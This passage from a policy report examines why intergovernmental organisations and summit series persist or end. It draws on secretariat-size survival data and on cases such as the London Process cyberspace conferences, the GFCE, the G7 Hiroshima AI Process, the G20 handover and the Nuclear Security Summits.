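At five years this comes to about 2.2, so an organisation with majority voting had almost nine times the risk of one that needed consensus. The risks were equal at about twelve years, and by thirty the organisation with majority voting had about an eighth of the risk. These multiples are rough, because they rest on the deaths of 12 organisations out of 60 with majority voting, which had lasted fifteen years on average. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that members need time to form stable coalitions, after which voting helps them avoid deadlock. Alternatively, members who lose early votes may leave or stop cooperating, so that only organisations whose members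 can tolerate losing survive for long.

### Do staff cause survival?

Staff and survival could be strongly associated even if secretariats did nothing to prolong an organisation's life, because governments give money and people to the organisations they value and are also reluctant to close them. NATO has a large staff because its members care about defence, and the same concern would protect it if it lost half its staff. Debre and Dijkstra accept that major powers' investment may explain both an organisation's strength and its survival. They claim only to have shown a correlation, and leave the cause to further research.

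The result holds when the model controls for the number of members, wars between them, falling national incomes and several other pressures, none of which had a significant effect on whether an organisation died. But no variable measures how much governments wanted each organisation in the first place.

The staff data are also incomplete. Exact numbers existed for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. Where the number was missing, Debre and Dijkstra relied on descriptions of the organisation's activities. If the literature gave no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy, they coded the organisation as small, and they treated its size as missing only if they found no information at all. A forgotten organisation might therefore count as small because it had died early and left few papers. Only four large organisations died, so a few such errors would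 matter. If four more of the dead organisations had employed more than 50 people, a rough calculation that ignores the control variables would put the ratio nearer 0.25 than 0.11. The difference between large and small organisations would still be big, but much less so than reported.

The staff figures also came from the last year in which each organisation appeared in the data. A dying body may lose its employees before it closes, in which case decline would have caused the small staff. Debre and Dijkstra checked this against older yearbooks and found that few organisations had crossed the 50-person line in either direction. Only two showed a fall in staff that could be a sign of slow decline. Shrinkage is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but governments may have given the most staff to the organisations they valued most from the beginning.

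The study has a more basic limitation for summit series. It includes only organisations with a secretariat, so it compares large secretariats with small ones, but not organisations that have a secretariat with those that don't. Applying the ratio of 0.11 to a summit series that hires five people would be a guess, and probably a bad one, because a staff of five would still count as small.

The case studies offer some support for a causal effect. UNESCO lost over a fifth of its income for reasons unrelated to its work, and its officials found donors and kept the budget process going. But UNESCO kept more than three-quarters of its income, and nobody can observe how it would have fared with the same money and a tenth of the staff. CORDIS's *Who gets to live forever?*, the report on the research project that includes the survival study, draws on about 140 interviews as well as statistics. It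 concludes that staff matter, but that they also need good leadership, a clear structure and allies outside the organisation.

### Large organisations that died anyway

Some organisations died despite having most of these advantages. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, searched for such cases among the full list of 534. They called an organisation major if it included at least half of the world's states, was highly institutionalised, or had at least 50 staff. As coded in the original dataset, 10 per cent of the major organisations had died, against 33 per cent of the minor ones. Among those with at least 50 staff, 5 per cent (6 of 126) had died.

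Dijkstra and Debre then checked the records by hand and found five more deaths, bringing the total to 21, or roughly 14 per cent of major organisations. They acknowledge that some entries are doubtful. One is a commission against pollution of the river Moselle that still has a working secretariat in Trier, and another is the OEEC, whose work passed to the OECD. They conclude only that the true number lies between one and two dozen.

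The following cases all had a substantial staff:

| Organisation | Years | Staff | Main cause of its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Refugee Organization | 1946–1952 | Nearly 2,900 in 1949 | Task partly done; main funder wanted it closed |
| Council for Mutual Economic Aid | 1949–1991 | 2,000 | Collapse of Soviet power |
| League of Nations | 1919–1946 | 158 | Governments wanted a new start after the war |
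| Central American Research Institute for Industry | 1956–1998 | 127 | Mismanagement |
| Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics | 1974–1988 | 82 | Competition from another organisation |
| Kagera river basin organisation | 1977–2004 | 76 | Staff had to flee the war in Rwanda |
| Western European Union | 1955–2011 | 60 | Competition from another organisation |

The League's officials did try to save it. When the German advance cut Geneva off in 1940, the Secretary-General, Joseph Avenol, resigned. His deputy, Sean Lester, stayed to preserve part of the League for after the war, while other officials moved to Princeton, Montreal, London and Washington. In 1944 some of them drafted a report to defend the League's reputation. These efforts did not outweigh the League's political problems. It had expelled the Soviet Union in 1939, the United States had never joined, and both were about to become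 leading members of the UN. At the 1945 San Francisco conference, which founded the UN, the League's representatives at first had no assigned seats.

The refugee organisation's staff did less to resist closure. The United States had paid more than half of the organisation's costs, about $400 million in under five years, and wanted it closed. Only 677 staff were left by the end of 1951, and they concentrated on an orderly handover of their work. The organisation's main assets were temporary camps in Western Europe, which were of little use to refugees elsewhere. NATO and the World Bank, by contrast, had headquarters and general expertise that their members could use for new purposes. By that reasoning, a technical secretariat should be easier to save if its staff can also work on other problems.

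The informatics bureau is the closest of these cases to the bodies that now deal with AI. It worked in a fast-changing field and had more than 50 staff and 40 member states. UNESCO was working on the same subject, and the bureau closed after fourteen years.

### Competition and overlap

*Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations*, a later study of the same 534 bodies, found that organisations that overlapped more with existing ones at their founding were more likely to survive, although the bureau's fate suggests that rivals are dangerous. The study measured overlap by how far each organisation did the same kinds of work as others in the same policy areas. The estimated chance of survival rose from about 58 per cent at the lowest overlap in the sample to about 90 per cent at the highest.

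Overlap between organisations might help them survive for at least two reasons. Secretariats with similar tasks might help one another by sharing information and paying for joint projects. Or governments might keep several similar organisations alive so that they can take each issue to the one most likely to give them what they want, which is known as forum-shopping. If secretariats were responsible, overlap should help even organisations with no members in common. But it helped only those that shared members, and only among bodies to which many of the most powerful states belonged. This favours the forum-shopping explanation, so some of the survival that seems to be due to officials may instead be due to governments wanting a choice of forum.

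In that study, organisations with an independent secretariat survived more often, and differences in overlap did not explain this. Debre and Dijkstra counted secretariat staff rather than measuring independence, so it is reassuring that the two studies agree. However, governments may also grant independence to the organisations they value most, which could partly explain why those organisations survive.

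Overlap does not guarantee useful work. In a subset of 43 regional economic organisations, 35 had at some time been zombies in Gray's sense. Among organisations with few powerful members, those with greater overlap were more likely to become zombies.

### The case against secretariats

The same qualities that help a secretariat survive can make it a burden, most obviously because staff need salaries and offices even in quiet years. The Wassenaar Arrangement has 13 employees, which suggests that governments can run a technical process with far fewer staff than Debre and Dijkstra's threshold, at least when national officials do most of the work.

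A permanent office can also make change harder. At UNESCO, established routines kept funds flowing during the crisis, but they also preserved the divisions between departments that made it difficult to set priorities. A summit host can drop a stale subject more easily than a secretariat, which may have a department for it with a director and a five-year plan.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes a line of research suggesting that when an organisation has done its job, its staff may also seek one new task after another to justify its existence. Such expansion is sometimes welcome. UN secretaries-general and their staff helped to develop peacekeeping, which the UN Charter did not provide for. But members then have to judge proposals from officials who know the subject better than they do and who stand to gain if the proposals are approved.

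The Basel Committee limits this danger by borrowing most of its staff, who have jobs to return to. The arrangement works as long as the member institutions are willing to lend good people and the BIS keeps housing them. Debre and Dijkstra left temporary contract staff out of their count because such people have less of a stake in an organisation's survival. A government that finds permanent officials too self-interested can copy the Basel Committee, but it would give up one of the ways a secretariat is supposed to keep an organisation alive.

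## Rotating hosts and control of the agenda

A government that hosts a summit commits money and reputation to it. For a year or more, its ministers want the meeting to go well, and officials from several departments may work on little else. The host also sets much of the agenda, and the next host can change it. The cyberspace conferences of 2011 to 2017, which participants called the London Process after the first host city, changed their subject in this way and then stopped. The G7 has rotated hosts since the 1970s and still meets, so a change of host does not have to end a series.

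### What a host controls

A host usually sets the date, draws up the guest list, chooses the themes and writes the first draft of whatever the meeting adopts. The date can matter a good deal, because a longer gap between meetings gives the host more time to consult, but officials elsewhere may change jobs in the meantime. The first three cyberspace conferences took place in successive years. The Dutch then took until April 2015 to prepare the fourth, and the fifth came 31 months later.

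Hosts have used the guest list in very different ways. Lea Kaspar of Global Partners Digital, an online human rights group that helped the Dutch government with this work, said at a review session in December 2017 that the Dutch had invited every civil society group that registered for their conference in The Hague (transcript in Internet Governance Forum, 2017). India also opened registration to everyone for the 2017 conference, but outsiders never learned how it chose among the applicants. *GCCS2017* (2017), a review Global Partners Digital published days after the event, cites official figures that put academia and civil society together at 5 per cent of participants. Several Indian groups that worked on the subject were not invited.

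Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, because everyone else must argue for changes to it. According to IDSA, South Korea prepared a statement before the 2013 conference and got the participants to agree to it. The Dutch let companies and civil society help with drafting. This was a first for the series, according to *Global Conference on Cyberspace 2015* (2015) by auDA, the body that runs Australia's internet domain. India showed a draft declaration only to some governments. When they could not agree on it, India issued a chair's statement, which needs only the chair's approval. Such a statement is therefore the easiest text to produce and probably the easiest for the next host to ignore.

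Leaders like these powers because they make a summit a good place to show what a country can do. Estrade's *World's Largest Conference on Cyber Space* reports that India's IT minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, hoped to show foreign delegates how the country's digital ecosystem was "becoming a beacon for development to the rest of the world". The Dutch budgeted 15 million euros for their conference, put four ministries in charge of it, and used the same week to promote Dutch technology companies. Hosting can also have lasting benefits. At the Budapest conference the British government, still acting as patron of the series, announced a two-million-pound centre to help other countries improve their cybersecurity.

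A host gets more credit for starting something than for finishing a predecessor's work. A new theme is associated with the country that introduced it. A report on how governments have carried out the previous conference's recommendations takes longer to write, interests fewer journalists, and may embarrass some of the guests. The agenda can therefore drift away from the series' original subject even when each host acts in good faith and runs a good conference by its own standards.

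### From London to The Hague

The British foreign secretary, William Hague, proposed the first conference at a security meeting in Munich in 2011, to discuss "rules of the road" for cyberspace. That year, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan submitted a rival proposal to the United Nations, a code of conduct that gave more weight to national sovereignty. The London conference had five themes: economic growth, social benefits, safe and reliable access, international security and cybercrime.

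In Budapest a year later, European governments made human rights the main topic. The Chinese representative asked whether this was a human rights conference or a cybersecurity conference. The Seoul conference added a sixth theme, capacity building, which means helping countries acquire the people, laws and technical teams they need to protect their networks. As many as 43 ministerial-level participants attended, but Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance that year overshadowed the meeting. IDSA also records complaints that governments, especially Western ones, dominated Budapest and Seoul too much.

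The Dutch tried to correct this by supporting 13 preparatory events in different parts of the world and treating the conference as the end of a long consultation. Twenty-one countries sent ministerial-level delegates, half the Seoul figure if the two counts are comparable, while Russia and China sent mostly local diplomats and academics. Speakers at the 2017 review mostly judged the Hague conference better than the New Delhi one, though Deborah Brown of the Association for Progressive Communications warned against idealizing it.

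### Mexico withdraws

The closing statement of the Global Conference on Cyberspace (2015), held in The Hague, welcomed Mexico's willingness to host the next conference in 2016 or 2017. Mexico later said it could not, and IDSA's history does not explain why. The Dutch formally handed the series to India on 20 December 2016, twenty months after their own conference and eleven months before the next. In January 2017, IDSA called the process "moribund" and advised the organisers to name future hosts well in advance.

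Any series can lose a host, but this one had no list of substitutes and nobody responsible for finding one, so one government's change of mind used up more than half the time between two meetings. India then had less than a year to choose a lead ministry, settle the themes and invite participants from around the world.

The Indian government also seems to have changed course during the preparations. Chinmayi Arun, whose research centre at National Law University Delhi was an official partner of the conference, said the preparations began openly, with consultation and many preliminary events. People involved told Arun that control then passed from one person to another and the process became less open. Olaf Kolkman of the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the internet's technical development, said the Dutch had avoided this problem by bringing the foreign, justice and economic ministries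 together early.

### What changed in New Delhi

India called its conference "Cyber4All" and gave it four themes: growth, digital inclusion, security and diplomacy. Comparing the closing statements of the last two conferences shows what survived. The statement from The Hague had eight subject headings.

| Heading in The Hague, 2015 | Treatment in New Delhi, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and social development | A main theme, with digital inclusion as another |
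| Internet governance | No section |
| Multistakeholder approach | No section; brief praise for broad participation |
| Cyber security | A main theme |
| Cyber crime | Part of the security theme |
| International peace and security | Two paragraphs under diplomacy, down from eleven |
| Freedom and privacy | No section |
| Capacity building | No section; a new Indian platform for sharing knowledge |

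Four of the eight subjects carried over on a generous count, but only two, growth and security, kept a section of their own. Counting headings is a crude method, since a heading may cover three paragraphs or eleven, but the losses follow a pattern. Most of what was dropped concerned limits on governments or other people's share in decisions.

The delegates in The Hague had also encouraged future hosts to keep freedom and privacy as a theme and to hold a civil society meeting beforehand. They expected the next conference to review progress on a set of recommendations about cybercrime. The New Delhi conference had no theme on freedom and privacy, and only one panel dealt directly with a free internet. Global Partners Digital organised its own civil society workshop. The closing statement, Global Conference on Cyberspace's *GCCS 2017* (2017), contains no review of the recommendations.

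Critics objected most to the text's neglect of human rights. Access Now, a digital rights group, pointed out that the phrase "human rights" never appears in its 42 paragraphs. A paragraph on disability does mention "the human right to a life of dignity". In 2015 the delegates had called for an "unequivocal" commitment to protecting rights. The new text supports freedom "with reasonable restrictions", calls for a body with legal authority to have illegal content removed, and stresses the leading role of governments in national security. It also warmly praises Indian government programmes, including Digital India and Startup India.

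Some participants gained from the change. India was the first host from outside the OECD, and the emphasis on inclusion attracted governments from poorer countries that earlier meetings had failed to reach. Global Partners Digital counted 26 ministers at the conference. Kolkman thought it had made no progress on security but found the sessions on India's social and economic problems eye-opening. Most of the written criticism comes from civil society groups, whose own role had shrunk, so it is weak evidence of what ministers from countries with few internet connections thought of the programme. But even if the agenda was better, India had chosen it, and the next host could have dropped it just as easily.

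### Why there was no sixth conference

The last conference, in New Delhi, was by far the largest. It had several times as many delegates as London, which had about 700, so attendance gave no sign that the series was about to end. The New Delhi statement called for a "formal collaborative framework" but did not name the next host. Three weeks later, Kolkman (2017) offered advice to the "yet unknown next host" in *Reflections on a Global and Cyber heavy week at GCCS and GFCE*.

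In December, some participants met in Geneva to discuss what had gone wrong, and most assumed there would be another conference in 2019. Kaja Ciglic of Microsoft pointed out that a new government took over every two years with almost no overlap, so each had to learn the work from scratch. Digital Watch's *Unpacking the Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* (2017), a summary of the session, records proposals to find a host early and to keep some work going between conferences. Kaspar thought the deeper problem was that nobody had institutionalised the process. The organisers had no written list of a host's duties, so nobody could hold them to those duties.

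These people were explaining a disappointing conference before it was apparent that the series had ended, but their complaints help explain that too. No one was responsible for calling a sixth conference, so the series could end without anyone cancelling it. It had no members who could vote to continue, and the next government to volunteer would have faced a large bill for a meeting whose purpose had become unclear. Some of the unpaid helpers were also losing patience. Matthew Shears of Global Partners Digital doubted that another nine months or a year of preparation would be worthwhile without firmer commitments from the host.

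Another possible explanation is competition from other processes. Talks in a UN expert group on state behaviour in cyberspace had collapsed earlier in 2017, and governments soon put their effort into new UN negotiations. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2020) described several processes that all claimed to identify or apply norms for cyberspace, some winding down while others started. A foreign ministry with two or three cyber diplomats could not attend them all. This probably made a sixth conference less attractive, but it doesn't explain why that conference had no host in November 2017, when the failure of the UN talks had if anything made another forum more useful.

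Much of the subject now has a permanent forum at the United Nations. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* describes a first substantive plenary in New York in July 2026, with threats, norms, international law and capacity building on the agenda. The mechanism is not a legal successor to the London Process, but governments kept discussing the same questions after the conferences ended because they still needed answers.

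### The forum that kept an office

One product of the London Process did survive. On 16 April 2015, the first day of the conference in The Hague, 29 countries, seven companies and six intergovernmental organisations launched the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), a forum for cyber capacity building. It connects countries that need help, for instance with setting up a team to respond to network attacks, with those that can provide it. Its founding declaration (2015) is not legally binding, but it established a small secretariat, which the Netherlands would initially house and pay for, and provided for a high-level meeting every year.

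The practical arrangements followed in November. According to the GFCE's *Report International kickoff meeting 2 & 3 November 2015* (2015), the secretariat had five people, and the Netherlands would chair the forum for four years, with a co-chair from another member. After that, the members would review the secretariat's operation, funding and location. The African Union and the Organization of American States had already offered to host the next meeting. The forum could thus meet in different countries without moving its records or staff.

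The two processes came together in New Delhi in 2017, when India was both host of the conference and co-chair of the forum. Members of the forum endorsed an agenda for capacity building. The next step was an action plan for the forum's annual meeting in June 2018 (GFCE, 2017), but the conference had no date or host for its next meeting.

The forum changed its subject too. Its founders had named four areas: cyber security, cybercrime, data protection and e-governance. The 2017 agenda had five: policy and strategy, incident management and critical infrastructure, cybercrime, culture and skills, and standards. Only two of the original four carried over, without data protection and e-governance, which is about the same as for the conference on the generous count. The difference is that the forum's members decided on the change. After the secretariat had consulted them for nine months, they approved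 the result by a silent procedure, under which a text passes unless somebody objects. By the definition used here, the change was a new mandate rather than drift.

The GFCE also kept the head of its secretariat. David van Duren held that post in 2017 and is listed as one of two directors in the GFCE's *Global Cyber Expertise Magazine* (2025). The secretariat is still in The Hague, now as part of a foundation with its own board. The forum has grown from 42 founding members to more than 260 members and partners, according to the GFCE. It now organises its own conference on capacity building, in place of the meeting it was supposed to attach itself to, and the second one took place in Geneva in May 2025.

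The forum's funding is less certain. Its plan for 2025 to 2027 requires 1.5 million euros a year, plus 250,000 for each regional office, or 2.75 million with five offices. The Dutch budget for the 2015 conference would have covered that annual total for more than five years. The GFCE (2025) wants to rely less on a small group of donors, and members who can reasonably afford to contribute are now "required" to do so. But the founding text made participation voluntary, and the United States has since decided to leave, as Infosecurity Magazine's *US To Leave Global Forum on Cyber Expertise* reports.

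Growth has also made the GFCE lose focus. In its *Strategic Guidance 2025* (2025), a steering committee of members complained that too many competing activities had blurred the forum's identity, and listed overlap with other bodies among the problems. Overlap was already a worry in 2017, when India, as host, promised a knowledge-sharing platform even though the GFCE had a standing office. Marília Maciel of DiploFoundation, a training organisation for diplomats, could not see how the platform differed from the forum, while Kolkman thought the two might complement each other.

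This pair does not show that five employees are enough to save a process, because the conference and the forum did different work. The comparison is still better than most, since the Dutch government hosted one of the conferences and paid for the forum's office, and many of the same people took part in both. But the conference asked governments to agree on how states should behave, where China and the Netherlands want different things. The forum helps governments train people and exchange good practice, and a member can benefit without giving anything up. An office might have found a sixth host for the conference without getting the governments that attended to agree on anything.

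The forum's staff could do little for the conference because their job was to prepare the forum's own annual meeting, in coordination with whichever government was hosting the larger conference. They had no authority to choose that government, keep the conference's files or convene it. The comparison would be better evidence of what a secretariat can do if the Dutch had given the same five people those duties in 2015.

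### Why the G7 and G20 keep meeting

The G7 has no secretariat either, but its members and the order in which they host are known in advance, so no country has to volunteer. France, the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada take turns, and the European Union is a permanent guest. A host that treats the others badly will be a guest of each of them before it hosts again, starting the following year.

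The G7's hosting order has survived failures. In 2020 the United States was due to host the leaders at Camp David. The pandemic prevented this, President Trump postponed the summit, and it never took place. Britain took over the presidency in January 2021 and held a summit that June. Mexico's withdrawal from the cyberspace series did more damage because no other country was lined up to host next.

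Fixed membership also lets the other members act against a host. Russia belonged to the group in 2014, when it was the G8, and was due to host that year's summit in Sochi. After Russia annexed Crimea, the other seven members refused to go and met in Brussels instead. Germany hosted in 2015, as planned. Delegates to the cyberspace conference in New Delhi could have stayed away, but they didn't belong to a fixed group that could meet elsewhere.

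The G20 also limits the host's control of the agenda in other ways. Through the troika, the previous host can explain unfinished work and the next host can prepare to take it on, though neither can overrule the current host. Some working groups also keep their leaders when the presidency changes. India and Britain, for example, have co-chaired the finance ministries' group on the world economy through several presidencies. A new host therefore inherits leaders it did not appoint, but it can still give them different priorities.

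Outside bodies do more to protect technical work, because a host cannot easily take the work away from them. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its secretariat sits at the OECD. The G20 established the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation, with an office at the BIS in Basel. If a summit host has no interest in one of these subjects, the leaders' declaration may include only one sentence about it, but the specialists continue their reviews.

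Leaders also have reasons to attend that are unrelated to the technical items. They can discuss a war, a tariff or a currency with most of the people who matter, and meet privately in the corridors. This makes the G7 and G20 much harder to end than a conference of ministers on one subject. But these reasons protect the meeting better than the agenda, so a group can easily pass the first of the four tests while its technical work fails the second.

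### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7's work on AI shows how an item can survive several changes of host. Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in May 2023, when governments were trying to respond to ChatGPT and similar systems. By the end of October, the members had agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Both are voluntary. Companies that follow them should, among other things, test their systems for risks before release, report serious incidents and publish what the systems can and cannot do.

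A code without any reporting would have depended on the next host's interest. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD for a way to track what companies were doing, and the OECD tested a questionnaire with companies and other organisations that summer. It opened the reporting framework in February 2025 and published the first reports in April. Companies describe in their own words how they assess risks, secure their systems and organise responsibility internally, and anyone can read and compare their answers.

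Japan kept promoting the subject after its year as G7 host ended. In May 2024 it used its turn as chair of the OECD's ministerial meeting to launch a group of supporting countries, most of them outside the G7. Canada, the host in 2025, was more interested in helping businesses and public services adopt AI, and the leaders' statement on AI that June reflected this. The reporting framework continued anyway, and by February 2026 it was also one of GPAI's key projects.

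Within two years, the leaders had therefore moved from discussing rules for the most advanced systems to discussing their use in the economy, while the earlier work continued in Paris. It helped that the members had a finished text, that they gave a small recurring task to an existing office, and that the first host stayed involved. Any one of these alone might not have been enough. The framework's survival does not mean that companies follow the code, since they write the reports themselves and the OECD does not audit them. A future G7 host could ignore the reports for a year without ending them, but if governments never use them, companies have less reason to keep writing them.

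### The G20 passes from South Africa to the United States

South Africa was due to pass the G20 presidency to the United States after the Johannesburg summit on 22 and 23 November 2025. Trump accused the South African government of persecuting its white minority, which it denied, and decided that no American official would attend. The United States also objected to the summit issuing a leaders' declaration without it. South Africa used its position as chair to put one forward anyway, and the leaders adopted it on the first day, although Argentina did not endorse it.

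Nobody of suitable rank was then available to receive the presidency. The United States proposed its acting ambassador, but President Cyril Ramaphosa's office refused to let a head of state hand over to a junior diplomat. Officials handled the formalities later. On 26 November Trump announced that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit, which the United States planned to hold at the president's golf resort near Miami in mid-December. The American presidency began on 1 December.

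This removed the previous host from the troika, which in 2026 should have consisted of South Africa, the United States and Britain, the host for 2027. The government with the most recent knowledge of unfinished work was now excluded. South Africa remained a member by its own account, and its officials said that they would sit out the American year and return under Britain. The G20 has no charter, and therefore no procedure for expelling a member or forcing a host to admit one.

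Secretary of State Marco Rubio also announced in early December that Poland would take part as a guest, and gave its economic success as the reason. G20 hosts have always invited extra guests, but leaving out a full member was new. It expanded the host's usual power over invitations into something close to control of membership for a year.

Rubio also reduced the programme to three themes: cutting regulation, affordable and secure energy supplies, and new technology. American officials wanted the group to return to its economic origins and focus on the leaders' summit and the finance ministers' work. Other members had reason to sympathise with part of this, because they too had complained about the number of working groups. But they had not agreed which groups to drop, and a host that makes the cuts alone is likely to keep the subjects it cares about.

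Some groups are at more risk than others. Work on financial regulation can continue at the Financial Stability Board, and the IMF will go on analysing the world economy regardless of the host's views. Work on climate, health or development that depends mainly on a yearly invitation is less protected, unless ministries stay in contact or another organisation takes over the papers. When Britain is host, it will control the guest list and the working groups. It can invite South Africa back and restart the work the Americans dropped, but its officials will first have to find the people who did that work in 2025.

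## Dependence on one government or one leader

A host has power over a summit series only during its turn, but a government that pays most of the bills, lends the staff or supplies the political backing can harm the process in any year, and the others may be unable to replace what it provided. The Nuclear Security Summits depended heavily on US President Barack Obama, who arranged for them to end before he left office. By contrast, the Clean Energy Ministerial, a yearly meeting of energy ministers that the Obama administration also helped to start, moved its secretariat out of the US government.

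### How a change of mind does harm

The lead government of a process is the one that started it, or that pays for or staffs a large part of it. Its share of the budget is the easiest kind of dependence to measure. If it pays a share s and then stops, the other members can keep spending at the same level only by raising their own payments by:

s ÷ (1 − s)

The United States paid 22 per cent of UNESCO's budget, so the other members would have had to pay 28 per cent more to replace its contribution. The International Refugee Organization got more than half its money from the United States, so its other members would have had to more than double their payments. A small increase in one member's share therefore matters much more when the share is already large.

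Money is only one of four channels through which a government's change of mind can do harm.

| Channel | What the process loses | What can limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Funds | Salaries, travel, translation, research | Many payers, reserves, a fixed scale of dues |
| Experts | Officials and scientists whom the government employs | Staff who work for the organisation itself |
| Prestige | Other leaders' reason to attend | Work that members need whoever attends |
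| Veto | Agreement on texts, budgets and new tasks | Majority votes, or projects that members can join separately |

A government that leaves an international body takes its money and specialists with it, but it also loses any power to veto the body's decisions. Whether the remaining members should prefer a hostile member to an absent one depends on what they need most from that government, such as its dues or its consent.

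A process that depends on one leader is even more fragile than one that depends on one government. A president's personal interest can bring dozens of other leaders to a meeting, but that influence ends with the president's term, even if the country's policy stays the same.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

In a speech in Prague in April 2009, Obama called for the world to secure all its vulnerable nuclear material within four years and promised a summit on nuclear security. The aim was to keep terrorists from getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which can be used to make a nuclear bomb. Civilian research reactors in many countries held such uranium, often under light guard. Leaders and senior officials from 47 countries met in Washington in April 2010. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014, and Washington in 2016, where the last one was held.

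The series had no treaty or secretariat and relied mainly on national pledges. Each government could bring its own promise, which diplomats called a house gift, without having to agree on one binding text. In 2010 Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit, and the last of it left the country days before the leaders met in Seoul. Groups of governments also made joint promises, known as gift baskets. In The Hague, 35 countries promised to meet the intent of the IAEA's security recommendations, which are otherwise optional.

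The summits relied on prestige instead of legal obligation. A president who had promised something in front of fifty other leaders had to report on it two years later, and officials at home could use that date to push a reluctant ministry or reactor operator. At the final summit, Obama said that countries had made 260 commitments and carried out three-quarters of them. He also said that they had removed or secured all the highly enriched uranium and plutonium at more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, over 3.8 tons in total.

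These figures come from the organiser. Governments chose and reported on their own pledges, so some probably promised things they had already planned to do. The removal of material is better evidence than the number of pledges, because uranium that has left a country can no longer be stolen there.

### A planned ending

In their 2016 communiqué, the leaders announced that the meeting "marks the end of the Nuclear Security Summit process in this format". Obama had less than ten months left in office. Russia, which has one of the world's two largest stocks of weapons material, had already refused to attend. A fifth summit would have needed another leader willing to put the same effort into a subject that rarely wins votes.

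The participants instead adopted five action plans, each for a body that would go on working after the summits:

- the United Nations, for treaties on nuclear terrorism and a Security Council resolution that obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists
- the IAEA, for security guidance, advisory missions and regular ministerial conferences
- INTERPOL, the international police organisation, for information about smugglers
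- the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a voluntary partnership, for exercises and workshops
- the Global Partnership against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which the G8 founded in 2002, for matching donors with projects

In the terms used for dissolved organisations, this was an unusually loose form of integration. The plans described what the summit's participants would do as members of the five bodies. The bodies had not adopted the plans, and many of their members had never attended a summit. The IAEA could not treat a plan written by about fifty governments as an instruction from its whole membership.

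About 40 governments also formed the Nuclear Security Contact Group to keep together the officials and experts who had prepared the summits. The group meets every year in Vienna alongside the IAEA's General Conference. This makes it easy to find a host, since the IAEA Statute requires the conference to take place and the delegates are already in the city. However, the group has no power over the five bodies, and its members are officials, who cannot give one another the publicity that presidents got from a summit.

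### Follow-through after 2016

The legal work lasted because a treaty amendment stays in force even if a later president loses interest. In 2005, governments agreed to extend the main treaty on protecting nuclear material, which had dealt mostly with international transport, to storage and use inside a country. The amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the treaty's parties, and the summits pressed for this repeatedly. It took effect in May 2016, five weeks after the last summit, and its parties held a review conference in 2022.

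Political attention was less durable. Matthew Bunn, Nickolas Roth and William Tobey of Harvard University concluded in *Revitalizing Nuclear Security in an Era of Uncertainty* (2019) that high-level interest had largely faded and that the remaining mechanisms had not filled the gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, regularly publishes an index that scores countries on nuclear security. The 2020 edition found that progress had slowed significantly, and the 2023 edition found that conditions were getting worse in dozens of countries.

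The index also counts the countries that hold at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material. There were 32 in 2012, 25 in 2014, 24 in 2016 and 22 in 2018, and still 22 in 2023. Most of the fall came before the summits ended, which fits the view that the leaders' deadlines mattered. But the biggest drop was over by 2014, two summits before the stall. The countries that gave up their material first probably had the least use for it, and the 22 that remain include all nine nuclear-armed states, so some of the slowdown would have come even with a summit every two years.

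One of the five successors, the Global Initiative, has stopped working in practice. The United States and Russia had chaired it together since 2006, and it suspended its meetings after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Moving work from a process that depends on one government to one that depends on two gives little protection if the two are rivals. The IAEA has continued to hold ministerial conferences on nuclear security, in 2016, 2020 and 2024, although the 2024 conference ended with a statement by its two co-presidents instead of a ministerial declaration.

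The planned ending thus kept the law and some of the experts but lost most of the leaders' attention. It is hard to say whether a fifth summit would have done better, since poor attendance could have shown publicly how little the subject now mattered. With little effort, the planners could have got the five bodies to adopt the plans as their own before the leaders went home.

### The Clean Energy Ministerial changes its home

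The Clean Energy Ministerial (CEM) began in 2010 as a forum in which large economies share policies and run joint projects on energy technology. Its yearly meeting moved from country to country, but the US Department of Energy housed the secretariat, so a change in US policy could have deprived the forum of its money, staff and files at once.

The members changed this at their seventh meeting, which the United States hosted in San Francisco on 1 and 2 June 2016. They chose the International Energy Agency (IEA) in Paris from a shortlist of international organisations, according to the IEA. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–2 June 2016* (2016) records that the agency's Governing Board still had to approve the decision. The IEA's 29 member countries accepted the proposal later that month. The first head of the new office had worked for the Danish foreign service and energy ministry.

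The Clean Energy Ministerial (CEM) says the international secretariat was part of CEM 2.0, an effort to give its projects better support. The IEA had its own reason to want the secretariat, because its ministers had told it in November 2015 to work more closely with large emerging economies, and nine of the CEM's members were outside the agency. None of these accounts mentions the American election, which was five months away. Whatever the motive, the secretariat had a new host before Donald Trump took office in January 2017.

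The nine outsiders included China, India, Brazil, Russia and Saudi Arabia. China was among the members that chose the IEA, and it hosted the next ministerial, although Velasco and colleagues thought it might not trust the OECD, with which the IEA is closely linked. It may have helped that the forum kept its own membership and its members continued to guide it, so the IEA provided an office but did not control the programme.

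### The forum under later administrations

In June 2017, days after Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, his energy secretary, Rick Perry, went to the Clean Energy Ministerial (CEM) in Beijing. The following year the United States helped launch two new CEM initiatives, on nuclear power and on capturing carbon dioxide from power plants and factories. Under President Biden, it hosted the thirteenth ministerial in Pittsburgh in September 2022.

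Trump's second administration has followed the same course. At the August 2025 meeting in Busan, South Korea, the United States announced two more initiatives (Clean Energy Ministerial, 2025). One, with India and Saudi Arabia, promotes cooking fuels such as liquefied petroleum gas and ethanol. The other, with Japan and Saudi Arabia, promotes geothermal energy and draws on extractive industries' expertise. More than 1,000 people attended the meeting.

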